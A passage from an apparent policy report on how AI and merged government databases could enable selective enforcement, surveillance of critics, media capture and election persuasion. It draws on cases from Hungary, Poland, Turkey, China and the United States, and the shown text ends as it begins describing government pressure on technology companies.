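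Courts can also yield to the executive. Turkey is trying more than 400 people together, which suggests that a government with cooperative judges can try large numbers of defendants.

This limit does not apply to penalties that need no court. If an official can open a tax audit, suspend a licence, cancel a grant or revoke a visa in one hour, 25 officials can penalise all 45,000 people in a year. Some of those people could sue afterwards, but they would have to find a lawyer and live with the penalty in the meantime.

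### Where governments have used AI

The example assumes that AI works well and that a government wants to misuse it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six real systems, including American licence-plate readers, a Dutch check on welfare applicants and facial recognition in Moscow. It found that governments had repurposed administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and that users often ignored rules meant to keep a person in control. These problems appeared in both democracies and autocracies. But six systems chosen partly because they suit surveillance can't show how common such misuse is. Sania, Ziosi and Barez also say that AI extends authoritarian practices and makes them cheaper, rather than creating them.

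No public evidence shows that officials used AI to single out Comey or James. The best-known American report of AI in political targeting concerns visas. In March 2025 Axios, citing State Department officials, reported that the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. The department says that a visa is a privilege and that the law excludes supporters of terrorism. That August it said it had revoked about 6,000 student visas, mostly for overstaying or breaking the law, including 200 to 300 for supporting terrorism.

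It is unclear how much the software contributed. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, a case brought by two academic associations, an immigration official testified in July 2025 that his analysts had worked from a list of more than 5,000 names and written reports on 100 to 200 people. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers hostile to Israel. The analysts seem to have done the work themselves, with the help of this existing list.

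Judge William Young ruled that September that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. In January 2026 he ordered that if the government moved against the immigration status of the associations' noncitizen members, a court should presume retaliation unless the government proved a legitimate reason. This reverses the burden in *Armstrong*. Three unions separately sued in October 2025 over the online monitoring itself, including its use of AI. They argue that fear of being monitored has stopped members from speaking freely.

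Most visa holders have weaker protection. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), the Supreme Court held that people in the country unlawfully generally can't use selective enforcement as a defence against deportation. Revoking a visa can make its holder deportable, so the revocation may both punish the holder and weaken this defence.

A programme from spring 2025 shows how few people automated screening needs, though it used ordinary database matching and did not target speech. Officials told a court that 10 to 20 employees had run the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database and found about 6,400 matches. The government then terminated thousands of students' immigration records, in some cases over minor or dropped charges. Students across the country sued, dozens of judges intervened, and the government restored the records within weeks.

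The State Department has since said that it continuously vets everyone with a valid US visa, more than 55 million people. Spending even twelve minutes a year on each person would take about 6,100 full-time staff, so software presumably does most of the sorting.

### Remedies

Agencies can log every search, including who made it and the reason given. Such logs have already exposed questionable searches. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that logs from Flock, the American licence-plate system, showed more than 50 police agencies running searches connected with protests. The group was able to report this because outsiders had obtained the logs. However, police can make such a log useless by entering "investigation" as the reason for every search.

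A log of searches would still not show which leads officials dropped. In the example above, the agency should have to keep all 45,000 leads, including those it ignored. That list would include people in a similar position who were not charged, which is the evidence the *Armstrong* defendants lacked. AI could therefore make selective prosecution easier to prove than it has ever been, provided that a law stops the agency from deleting the list and lets a judge see it without requiring the defendant to prove much of his case first.

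The list would also allow statistical tests. If a tenth of the leads concerned opposition supporters and were as serious as the rest, a neutral choice of 450 cases would include about 45 of them. Ninety would be about seven standard deviations above that, which chance can't plausibly explain. In a similar test in 2023, researchers with access to tax records found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of others, although it does not record race. But statistics are little use to a single defendant like İmamoğlu. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court refused to accept a statistical pattern of racial bias in death sentences as proof of bias in one man's case.

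Publishing the selection criteria is a weaker remedy. It would stop an agency from listing opponents by name, but published criteria can still lead an agency to them. Hungary's office had a published mandate to look for foreign influence on politics, and that led it to the government's critics. Tax and fraud agencies also have good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, because some people would stay just below them if they knew what they were.

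Requiring a court's approval before a serious penalty takes effect would do the most to curb selective enforcement, because it would bring audits, licences and visas back under the limit that AI removes. It would also slow honest enforcement, so it makes sense only for penalties that can ruin someone. It would offer little protection where the government has replaced the judges, as in Turkey.

A narrow ban is easier for judges to apply. Since 1998 American law has made it a crime for the president, the president's staff and most cabinet members to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer or to drop an audit. The attorney general is exempt, and no equivalent law bars a president from asking for a particular person to be prosecuted. Congress could pass one, though a president who controls the Justice Department would have little reason to fear being charged under it before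 leaving office.

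## Keeping government databases apart

Forbidding a president to order tax audits does little good if his staff can search the tax records themselves. Most democracies therefore restrict what data one government agency may pass to another. Germans call the underlying principle informational separation of powers, under which data given to one public body for one purpose must not flow freely to others. BvD (2023), the German association of data protection officers, traces the idea to a 1983 constitutional ruling and considers it neglected today.

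### The German census judgment

In March 1982 West Germany passed a law for a full census the following year. It required people to answer questions about their work, housing, main source of income and religious affiliation, or risk a fine. It also allowed local authorities to compare the answers with their registers of residents and correct the registers. The plan led to mass protests and more than a thousand constitutional complaints, as Albers recounts in *Zensus Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz* (2024).

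The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* held that people may in principle decide who receives their personal data and what happens to it. Parliament can restrict this right only for an overriding public interest. A law that makes people hand over data must specify what the data is for, and officials may collect only what that purpose requires and use it for nothing else. This rule, called purpose limitation, applies even when one agency asks another for help.

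The court was concerned less with intimate secrets than with harmless details, which computers can combine into a profile of a person. It reasoned that no personal data is therefore insignificant any longer. People who can't tell what officials know about them will try not to attract attention, for example by staying away from a demonstration. The court thought this would harm democracy as well as the individual, because a free society needs citizens who take part.

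Statisticians can't predict every use of a census, so the court relaxed purpose limitation for them, on condition that they kept individual answers confidential and deleted names and other identifiers as soon as possible. But it struck down the plan to compare census answers with the residents' registers. The law forbade officials to use what they learned against the person who had answered, but the court found this inadequate because registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so nobody could foresee who would end up using it.

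Germany held the census in 1987, once safeguards were in place, according to the blog Data protection for everyone (2023). Municipalities could now receive individual answers only without names and addresses, and only if they kept their statistics office separate from the rest of the administration (*Volkszählung 87 Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*).

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 April 2013* applied similar reasoning to the police and the intelligence services, whose data must generally stay separate. It still accepted the basic structure of a joint counter-terrorism database because the database mainly helped each service request information from the others.

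The principle leaves parliament considerable discretion. In 1983 the court warned that a uniform personal identifier would let authorities link their records into profiles. In 2021 the German parliament nevertheless extended the personal tax number to dozens of other registers, so that people would not have to give the same information repeatedly.

### American privacy law

The US Supreme Court has never clearly recognised a comparable constitutional right, so the separation of federal databases depends on statutes. The main one is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. It bars federal agencies from disclosing a citizen's or permanent resident's record without written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. One exception covers officials of the same agency who need the record for their work. Another covers "routine uses", which must be compatible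 with the purpose for which the agency collected the data, but the agency itself defines those uses by publishing a notice.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires a written agreement when agencies compare databases to check who qualifies for benefits or to recover overpayments. Agencies must also verify a match and give the person a chance to contest it before they stop a payment. The act exempts some matches made for tax and law enforcement purposes.

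Tax records have stronger protection. After Richard Nixon's White House sought tax information about his enemies, Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code in 1976 to make such information confidential unless a listed exception applies. An official who deliberately discloses it can go to prison for up to five years. One exception lets agencies obtain limited information, such as an address, for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, but the request must include the person's name and address.

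### How separate records become one file

To combine two databases, an agency has to work out which records belong to the same person. This is easy if both use the same identifier, such as a Social Security number. If they don't, the agency can compare names and birth dates and estimate the odds that two records match, a method called probabilistic matching.

For each detail that matches, the software divides how often that detail matches in two records of the same person by how often it matches by chance. It then multiplies these ratios. Suppose each detail matches 95 percent of the time for the same person, with typing errors and name changes causing the mismatches. Two strangers share a birth date one time in 25,000, a first name one time in 200, a common surname one time in 250, and a rare surname one time in 100,000. The second database lists 200 million people, including the person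 in question.

| | Common surname | Rare surname |
|---|---|---|
| Same birth date | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Same first name | 190 | 190 |
| Same surname | 240 | 95,000 |
| Product | 1.1 billion | 430 billion |
| Odds of a true match, after dividing by 200 million | About 5 to 1 | About 2,100 to 1 |

So even when all three details agree, roughly one match in six is wrong for people with the common surname. The real risk may be higher because first names and surnames are related. A woman called Garcia, for example, is more likely than average to be called Maria. Errors will therefore fall most heavily on communities that share a small number of names. If the last four digits of a Social Security number also agreed, the odds that the match is correct would be about 9,500 times higher, making it almost certainly right, so it matters whether a state hands over those digits along with its voters'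 names.

Once an agency has linked the records, it can use AI to search them. A language model can read scanned letters and case notes that were never in a common format. An official can ask it in ordinary words for people who fit a description, and it can score everyone in the database by how well they fit.

A government can misuse linked records without advanced AI. Sania and colleagues traced six systems through ten stages, from the original idea to present use. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities combined medical, utility and location records with data on second-hand cars. They gathered information with sophisticated image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determined whom the authorities detained. Moscow's metro introduced face recognition as a way to pay fares, and the system also drew on passport and public-service databases.

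Sania and colleagues recommend strict rules on sharing data between agencies and limits on how long agencies keep it. But they looked only for features that help authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them to later research. Their study therefore can't explain why Amsterdam dropped its welfare-fraud system after tests showed it did worse than the existing method, while Moscow's system kept expanding.

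### A million false flags

An agency looking for something rare can make mistakes even when it links records correctly. Suppose it checks 200 million records for 20,000 people who should not be on a list. The software finds all 20,000 but also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else, or about a million people. Only about 2 percent of those flagged are true cases. For half the flags to be correct, the software would have to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 people instead of one in 200.

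Checking flags against a second database helps remove false ones if its errors are unrelated to those in the first. If the check wrongly confirmed only 5 percent of the false flags, 50,000 would remain, and 29 percent of the people still flagged would be true cases. But if neither database had recorded that someone became a citizen, the check would wrongly confirm that person's flag.

People can also check the flags. At ten minutes each, this would take about 95 full-time staff one year. A national government can easily afford that, so cost is a poor reason for acting on unchecked flags.

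A smaller version of this problem arose in California before the November 2026 election. The Justice Department said it had found 20,000 "likely" noncitizens on the state's voter roll and asked courts to make officials set their ballots aside. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 42 percent of the names were not on the current roll and that the list included naturalised citizens, according to KJZZ's *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots* (2026). Much of the list was therefore useless for identifying ballots to set aside, though 42 percent is not the share of people wrongly identified as noncitizens, since some may have been noncitizens who had left the roll. Lower courts refused the request, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene the night before the election.

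### The consolidation of 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 Trump signed an order against "information silos". It required agencies to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, and to seek "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so courts have had to decide what the older statutes permit.

DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had already sought access to Social Security records, which cover nearly everyone in the country. A judge in Maryland restricted that access, but on 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court restored it while the case continued, with three justices dissenting.

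In January 2026 the government told the Maryland court that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server. It also said that one staff member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to examine voter rolls and overturn election results in some states. The government said it had seen no evidence that the group received Social Security data.

The tax service agreed in April 2025 to help immigration enforcement find people. Immigration officials asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 that August. In November a federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing. In February 2026 an appeals court hearing a separate challenge declined to block the agreement. Days later, Kollar-Kotelly found that the tax service had broken the law about 42,700 times by answering requests that lacked a proper address.

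The two rulings can be reconciled. The tax code lets an agency confirm the address of someone it is already investigating, but only if the agency supplies an address first. Without that requirement, the agency could use tax records to locate people it knew only by name.

SAVE, an immigration database dating from 1986, originally helped agencies check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Reichmann explains in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* that the administration added native-born citizens and Social Security records and let users search in bulk. She also describes a separate "data lake" at the immigration agency, which includes tax, biometric, employment and medical records.

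In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the expanded SAVE system broke federal privacy law. On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend her ruling (CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*). The majority thought the challengers would probably lose because a 1996 statute lets the Department of Homeland Security request sensitive information. The suspension lasts while the appeal continues and does not settle the case (Mint's *Trump’s voter verification system returns*).

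The majority also pointed out that federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, which limited how states could use SAVE before November. That rule protected voters without requiring anyone to decide whether the database was lawful or accurate. It still allows checks on individual voters, and states can resume systematic removals after the election.

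The Justice Department also demanded unredacted voter rolls, including driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers. It planned to compare them with SAVE, which often flags naturalised citizens by mistake because its data can be out of date, as Sneed reports in *Appeals court deals biggest setback yet to Trump DOJ’s demands* (2026). Some states supplied their rolls, but the department sued 30 others and Washington, D.C.

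The Justice Department lost its voter data lawsuits almost everywhere. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) counted final rulings in 26 cases by mid-October, eight of them assigned to judges Trump appointed. In the Oregon case, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that the usual presumption of proper conduct "no longer holds" for the department.

Most of the later suits relied on a 1960 civil rights law that lets the attorney general demand election records that "come into" officials' possession. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for Michigan (CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information*). On 10 November a Delaware judge reached the same conclusion. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware federal judge dismisses DOJ case asking for electronic voter info* (2026) explains that the state compiles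 its electronic roll itself, so the roll never came into its possession. WHYY's *Judge rejects feds’ attempt to obtain Delaware’s private voting data* reports that, by the count of a lawyer for voters in the case, all 28 district courts that had ruled had decided against the Justice Department.

Separately, a judge in Washington struck down the department's policy of collecting voter rolls to compare with immigration databases. On 2 November she refused to pause her ruling during the appeal (Berg's *DOJ Loses Bid To Revive Voter Roll Checks Ahead Of Election* (2026)). KJZZ reports that a court order the same night barred the administration from sending lists of alleged noncitizens to election officials anywhere in the country, because that practice probably violated the Privacy Act.

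### The case for merging

Keeping databases separate has drawbacks. Congress's audit office has estimated that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. When the Treasury gained temporary access to Social Security's full death records, it prevented or recovered more than $31 million in improper payments in five months. Sharing data can also correct errors, such as voter rolls that still list someone who has died or moved to another state. It can save people a lot of paperwork too. Estonia generally does not let agencies ask people for information that another part of the state already holds.

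None of these examples requires a single pool of data. The Treasury compared payments with one kind of record for one purpose. Estonia's agencies keep their own databases and answer each other's requests through a common exchange, which logs every request. People can look up many of the requests made about them. A pool is most useful when officials don't know what they are looking for. It can help them discover a new kind of fraud, but it can also help someone search for damaging information about an opponent.

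Merging databases can also make the data worse. The German court warned that people who distrust the census may not answer truthfully. Immigrants without legal status may stop filing tax returns if they expect the tax service to pass on their addresses. The government would then lose revenue as well as the information it wanted.

### What survives a hostile executive

The table compares privacy statutes with four practical barriers, first when an executive has a majority willing to change the law and then when it breaks the law.

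| Barrier | Executive changes the law | Executive breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in statutes | Disappear | Depend on courts and officials |
| Separate keys | A new law can move the keys | Hold while the keyholder refuses |
| Query logs | A new law can end them | Leave evidence if outsiders have a copy |
| Data held by states | A new law can require its transfer | Holds unless agents seize the data |
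| Deletion | Protects data already deleted | Protects data already deleted |

Giving each person a different identifier in each database makes the databases difficult to link, even for someone who has copies of both. Austria does this for each area of government, such as tax or health. Software derives the identifiers from a master number in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse, so officials can't match them without help from the office that controls the master register. The independent data protection authority controlled it until a 2018 law gave the job to a government minister. The identifiers were still infeasible to reverse, but the executive no longer needed an outsider's cooperation to match them. Even without the identifiers, an agency can try to match records by name and birth date.

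Query logs don't stop anyone from looking at data, and they become much less useful once the data leaves the system that keeps the logs. After the Social Security disclosures, the government could not say exactly what data its staff had put on the outside server or whether it was still there.

The American cases involved the same executive, courts and privacy statutes but had nearly opposite results, which shows how much depends on who has the data when a dispute begins. The federal government already held the Social Security records, so the challengers had to persuade judges to stop it from using them. When the Supreme Court suspended the lower courts' orders, officials could resume using the records at once. The states held their voter rolls, so the Justice Department had to win in court before it received anything, and every month of litigation helped the states.

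That advantage isn't secure. The rulings for Michigan and Delaware depend largely on three words in a 1960 statute, which Congress could amend. They also still allow the department to seek individual registration documents if it gives a proper reason. Compiling a roll from millions of forms by hand would be impractical, but AI that reads scanned documents might make it feasible. Federal agents can also take records with a search warrant, as the FBI did in January 2026 when it removed ballots and other records of the 2020 election from Fulton County, Georgia.

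Only deletion works against both kinds of executive, because no law or warrant can recover data that no longer exists. In 2015 New York City introduced an identity card open to immigrants without legal status, under rules that let the city destroy its copies of applicants' documents at the end of 2016. After Trump's election, two state legislators sued to stop the destruction, but a judge ruled for the city in 2017. By then the city had stopped keeping copies of new applicants' documents. A government can't delete pension or tax records, since it may need them for decades. But it can delete data it no longer needs, and it has to do so before an executive who wants the data takes office.

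## Control of the press and surveillance of critics

Officials who misuse prosecutors or databases often get caught because someone leaks a document to a journalist, which gives a government good reason to control the press. Media censorship is the most common tactic among autocratizing governments, and Nord and colleagues find it in 32 of the 44 countries on their list. V-Dem also asks its experts about indirect forms of censorship, such as awarding broadcast frequencies or government advertising for political reasons.

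### Control without a censor

Governments can withhold state advertising from critical newspapers, as Scheppele describes. Bea Bodrogi, a lawyer for independent Hungarian newsrooms, told the investigative journalism network GIJN that state advertising under Orbán reached about 80 percent of the media sector but none of the independent outlets.

A weakened media company is easier for the government's allies to buy. In 2009 the Turkish authorities fined Doğan, then the country's largest media group, about $2.5 billion over unpaid taxes. In 2018 Doğan sold its main newspapers and television channels to Demirören, a conglomerate close to Erdoğan. Demirören borrowed much of the price from a state bank.

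Broadcasters also need licences. Fidesz nominated every member of Hungary's Media Council, and the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, over late paperwork and similar breaches. Klubrádió lost its Budapest frequency in February 2021 and continued online. Radio Free's *A shrinking space* (2021) points out that bureaucratic methods like this make an attack look like routine law enforcement and help hide it from the public.

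Lawsuits can wear a newspaper down even if it wins them. By 2020 Polish politicians, state companies and others close to the ruling Law and Justice party had brought or threatened more than 50 legal cases against *Gazeta Wyborcza*, a leading liberal daily. A language model could make such cases cheaper to bring by checking every article for statements that could be grounds for a lawsuit. Editors under this pressure may start dropping stories, and it is hard to document how many.

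### KESMA and Index

In 2018 Orbán's allies put most of their media under one owner. Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán's, gave his media companies to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). Nearly all the other government-friendly owners followed within hours, according to IPI's *One Hungarian media monster to rule them all*. The Reuters Institute counted 476 media companies in the merger, and SEENPM's *Establishment of KESMA exacerbates the overall risk to media pluralism in Hungary* describes more than 470 outlets. The government then declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from competition review.

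Businesspeople don't normally give away hundreds of media outlets, so the donations suggest that these owners had been serving the government's interests as well as their own. The government's reach also extended beyond KESMA to TV2, the second-largest television station. Social Europe, a political magazine, puts Fidesz's control at 80 percent of print and electronic media. City residents could still find other news online, but Mertek's *Centralised Media System* (2019) found that independent newspapers were almost impossible to buy in smaller places.

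Index, then Hungary's most-read news site, was not part of the pro-government media conglomerate KESMA. In March 2020 a businessman who had run pro-government media bought half of the company that sold Index's advertising. In July the head of the foundation that owned Index dismissed its editor-in-chief, Szabolcs Dull, who had warned publicly that the site's independence was in danger. Two days later more than 70 journalists, most of the newsroom, resigned.

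The owner kept the site's name and much of its audience, but that autumn many of the former staff launched Telex, which became one of the country's leading news sites. Because Telex relies heavily on contributions from thousands of readers, the government could not silence it by withdrawing advertising or pressuring one wealthy owner. Prosecutors who resign can't start a rival prosecution service in the same way.

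A new government that tries to undo its predecessor's capture of the media can appear to be capturing the media too. According to Social Europe, Magyar proposed after his victory that state television and radio stop broadcasting news until they could report impartially, with a committee of all the parliamentary parties helping to ensure this. The committee matters more than the suspension, because without it the new government would have taken over its predecessor's control of the broadcaster.

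### Pegasus in Hungary and Poland

Governments can also use spyware to find out what journalists are working on and who is helping them. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator access to everything on a phone and can switch on the microphone and camera. The investigative outlet VSquare reported that Hungary bought it through a private intermediary. In July 2021 an international group of journalists reported on a leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected, including about 300 from Hungary. Forensic tests found Pegasus on several of the phones, including that of Szabolcs Panyi, a reporter at the Hungarian investigative site Direkt36, but a number's presence on the list did not by itself prove that anyone had hacked the phone.

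The others selected included businessmen, a lawyer and a former ambassador. Direkt36 reported that the list also included government security staff, among them the president's bodyguards and an intelligence officer. Such surveillance can expose officials who have talked to journalists and deter others from doing so.

In Hungary, surveillance on national security grounds needs only the justice minister's approval. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly found fault with the country's surveillance laws, first in a 2016 judgment, according to IntelliNews' *Orban-gate scandal reveals Hungarian intelligence derailed probe into operation against opposition Tisza*. In January 2022 Hungary's data protection authority concluded that the Pegasus cases it had examined were lawful, and prosecutors closed their own investigation that June. A law this permissive makes it easy to find surveillance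 lawful. The European Parliament concluded in 2023 that the Hungarian government had used spyware as part of a campaign against media freedom.

In March 2026, weeks before the election, the government brought espionage charges against Panyi. Insight Hungary's *Hungary brings espionage charges against investigative journalist* (2026) reports that he denied the accusations and said a recording used against him had been heavily edited.

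In Poland, the anti-corruption agency bought the Pegasus spyware in 2017 with 25 million zloty from a fund for crime victims. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition politician, was hacked 33 times in 2019, while he was running his party's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored messages from his phone. The surveillance did more damage to Brejza because the government also controlled a national broadcaster.

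Law and Justice denied using Pegasus against the opposition and said courts had approved the surveillance. Courts did approve it, but judges said nobody had told them what kind of tool the agency would use. A judge who sees only the agency's side of a secret request may therefore offer little more protection than a minister would.

The inquiries in Poland went further than those in Hungary because the opposition controlled the Senate. In September 2023 a Senate committee concluded that using Pegasus was unlawful and had made the 2019 election unfair. After the government changed, the justice minister, Adam Bodnar, reported that agencies had used it against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many of them may have been ordinary criminal suspects.

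### When software can listen

In a country of millions, 300 or 578 targets is a small number. Governments target so few people partly because spyware is expensive and partly because somebody has to listen to what it collects. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of 16 million people.

Suppose each person under surveillance produces four hours of recorded speech a day and an analyst can listen to six hours. OpenAI charged 36 cents to transcribe an hour of audio when it opened its Whisper speech-recognition model to business customers in 2023.

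| | 300 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recorded per day | 1,200 hours | 400,000 hours |
| Analysts needed to listen | 200 | About 67,000 |
| Cost of transcription per day | $432 | $144,000 |

Transcription for 100,000 people would cost about $53 million a year, which a national government could afford. Language models could then summarise the transcripts and search them for a journalist's name. The models would make mistakes, but an agency looking for sources could have people listen only to the passages the software found. Hacking 100,000 phones with spyware would still be expensive, so AI adds most to surveillance where the government can already collect material in bulk, such as telephone calls and social media posts.

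Another limit on surveillance is that an agency monitoring a minority needs staff who speak the minority's language, and some of them may sympathise with the people they are monitoring. Machine translation reduces the number of such staff the agency needs.

There is no public evidence that Hungary or Poland used AI to sort through what Pegasus collected, but Hungary did buy other tools for analysing data in bulk. VSquare reports that in March 2026 Hungary renewed licences for Cobwebs, which monitors activity on the web, and Webloc, a related product that tracks phones using location data from apps and advertising.

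That same month Direkt36, citing police documents, reported an alleged secret-service operation against the computer systems of Magyar's party. The government rejected the claim. If software had done the work of the police officers who wrote those documents, there might have been no documents for a journalist to obtain.

### Face recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can help a government suppress protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with local police purchases of face-recognition software. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local police bought substantially more of the software in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

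Finding out whether the software worked was harder. Police buy most of it in places where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places that had already bought more face-recognition AI for their police than it did elsewhere. AI bought by other public bodies had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because these places were richer or more modern.

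Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces that bought more of the software later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI can let a government maintain political control with fewer people. The contracts also helped the software companies, which had produced about 49 percent more software products two years after their first contract from a place with recent unrest.

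The study doesn't show that face recognition keeps the Chinese government in power, as the researchers acknowledge. China also had no independent courts or opposition parties to weaken the effect. Hungary offers a partial comparison. In 2025 its parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to use face recognition to identify and fine participants. More than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police announced that they would not take action against attendees. Identifying some of the marchers would probably have been much easier than fining thousands of them less than a year before an election.

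### Experiments on AI persuasion

A government needs to change people's minds more when it has less control over the streets. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at institutions including Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy in a text chat with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

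AI was more persuasive than every group of humans it was compared with. Its advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary people, 4.6 over elite debaters and 5.9 over professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, it also raised about three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers, although participants had only £1 each to give.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This would help a government that controls the outlets people might use to check the claims.

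The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Unlike voters in an election, participants were paid to hold conversations that lasted about 14 minutes, and no rival was trying to win them back. They also rated single policies rather than choosing between parties they had known for years. Suppose a campaign persuaded 5 percent of voters to have such a conversation, and each point of attitude change won one vote per hundred of those voters, which is a generous assumption. The campaign would gain about 0.6 percentage points if the election were held immediately and 0.1 if it were held ten months later. That could decide a very close election, especially if the conversations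 took place in the final week. It would not have changed the outcome in Hungary, where Tisza led Fidesz by about 16 points.

### Hungary's 2026 campaign

In January 2026, Szelényi predicted in *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary's High-Stakes Election* that Fidesz would campaign with unprecedented methods. Fidesz then used AI on a scale that Demény, Krekó and colleagues had not seen from any other EU government (*Synthetic Influence*, 2026). Most of the material was video, so the campaign did little to test the conversational persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

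One Fidesz video showed a girl waiting for her father, then soldiers executing him in a war. Another, from Orbán's campaign chief, showed a fake Magyar announcing pension cuts. The National Resistance Movement, a pro-government campaign group, published a cartoon that was played 28 million times and a video of Magyar in a straitjacket. Ellenszél, a news site linked to the opposition Democratic Coalition, made fake interviews with Hungarians living abroad, which each got between 141,000 and 330,000 views.

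These totals exaggerate how many people the videos reached, since Hungary has about 8.1 million registered voters. A Christmas video with 17 million plays reached at least 1.9 million different users through advertising, according to Facebook's records.

Captured media helped spread the material. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) reports that a public media news programme broadcast part of an AI-generated video, including a fake interview about a supposed Tisza tax increase, without telling viewers that it was artificial. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" that included a tax on pets.

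Fidesz lost one of its main channels before the campaign began, when Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025 rather than comply with new transparency rules. Their filters missed some ads. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that 457 political ads from Fidesz and two opposition parties appeared on Meta's platforms in the first six weeks of 2026. But the media researcher Ágnes Urbán told Teczár (2026, *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*) that the ban was still hugely important, because Fidesz could no longer use its money as effectively.

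None of these studies measured whether the AI material changed votes. The closest evidence is a telephone survey of 1,000 people in late March. About 73 percent said they had seen political videos they believed were AI-generated or manipulated, and 90 percent found the use of such videos in politics entirely unacceptable. Of those who had seen them, 37 percent said they had at some point mistaken a fake video for a real one.

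The survey could count only fakes that people recognised, at the time or later. While 88 percent of Tisza supporters said they had seen AI videos, only 53 percent of Fidesz supporters did. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of these videos or mistaken more of them for real footage.

Researchers at Political Capital, the Budapest institute that ran the survey, draw different conclusions from the result. Krekó and colleagues call the AI campaign "only partially successful", while Political Capital (2026) infers from Fidesz's remaining support that the party's campaign had a significant impact. But many of the party's remaining voters might have supported it without seeing any of the videos. The government's main message does seem to have lost ground, as Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* reports that the share of people who saw an immediate threat of war fell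 from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. Urbán suspects that the propaganda even mobilised people who disliked it, particularly the young.

Claims that a fake decided an election elsewhere have the same weakness. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss how to buy votes. Demény and colleagues infer that it affected the result because the rival party Smer won by 4.9 points after leading by 0.5 and 1.5 points in two late polls, but ordinary polling error could explain the difference.

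One part of the Hungarian campaign could have allowed a better test. Two Facebook pages of unknown origin ran 473 ads, many of them AI-generated war videos, aimed at a single constituency of about 76,000 voters where the justice minister was standing. Researchers could compare the change in Fidesz's vote there with the change in similar constituencies. A single constituency has too many peculiarities for a firm answer, but the comparison would probably show an effect as large as ten points.

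## When governments pressure technology companies

Google and Meta unintentionally hampered Orbán's 2026 campaign by refusing political advertising in the EU. Private companies now own much of what an executive needs to watch or persuade people, including location records, app stores, social networks and the AI models that can search all of it. A company can act as a check by refusing to provide these, much as an official can by refusing to sign an order. But a company has shareholders, competitors and staff in many countries, and a government can use all of them against it.

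### How governments apply pressure

The harshest method is to threaten local staff. In September 2021, Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny's organisation was running an app called Smart Voting, which told people which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The *Washington Post* later reported that Russian agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her to get the app removed within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, and the agents found her there. Apple's representative had a similar experience. Both companies removed the app on 17 September, the first day of voting.

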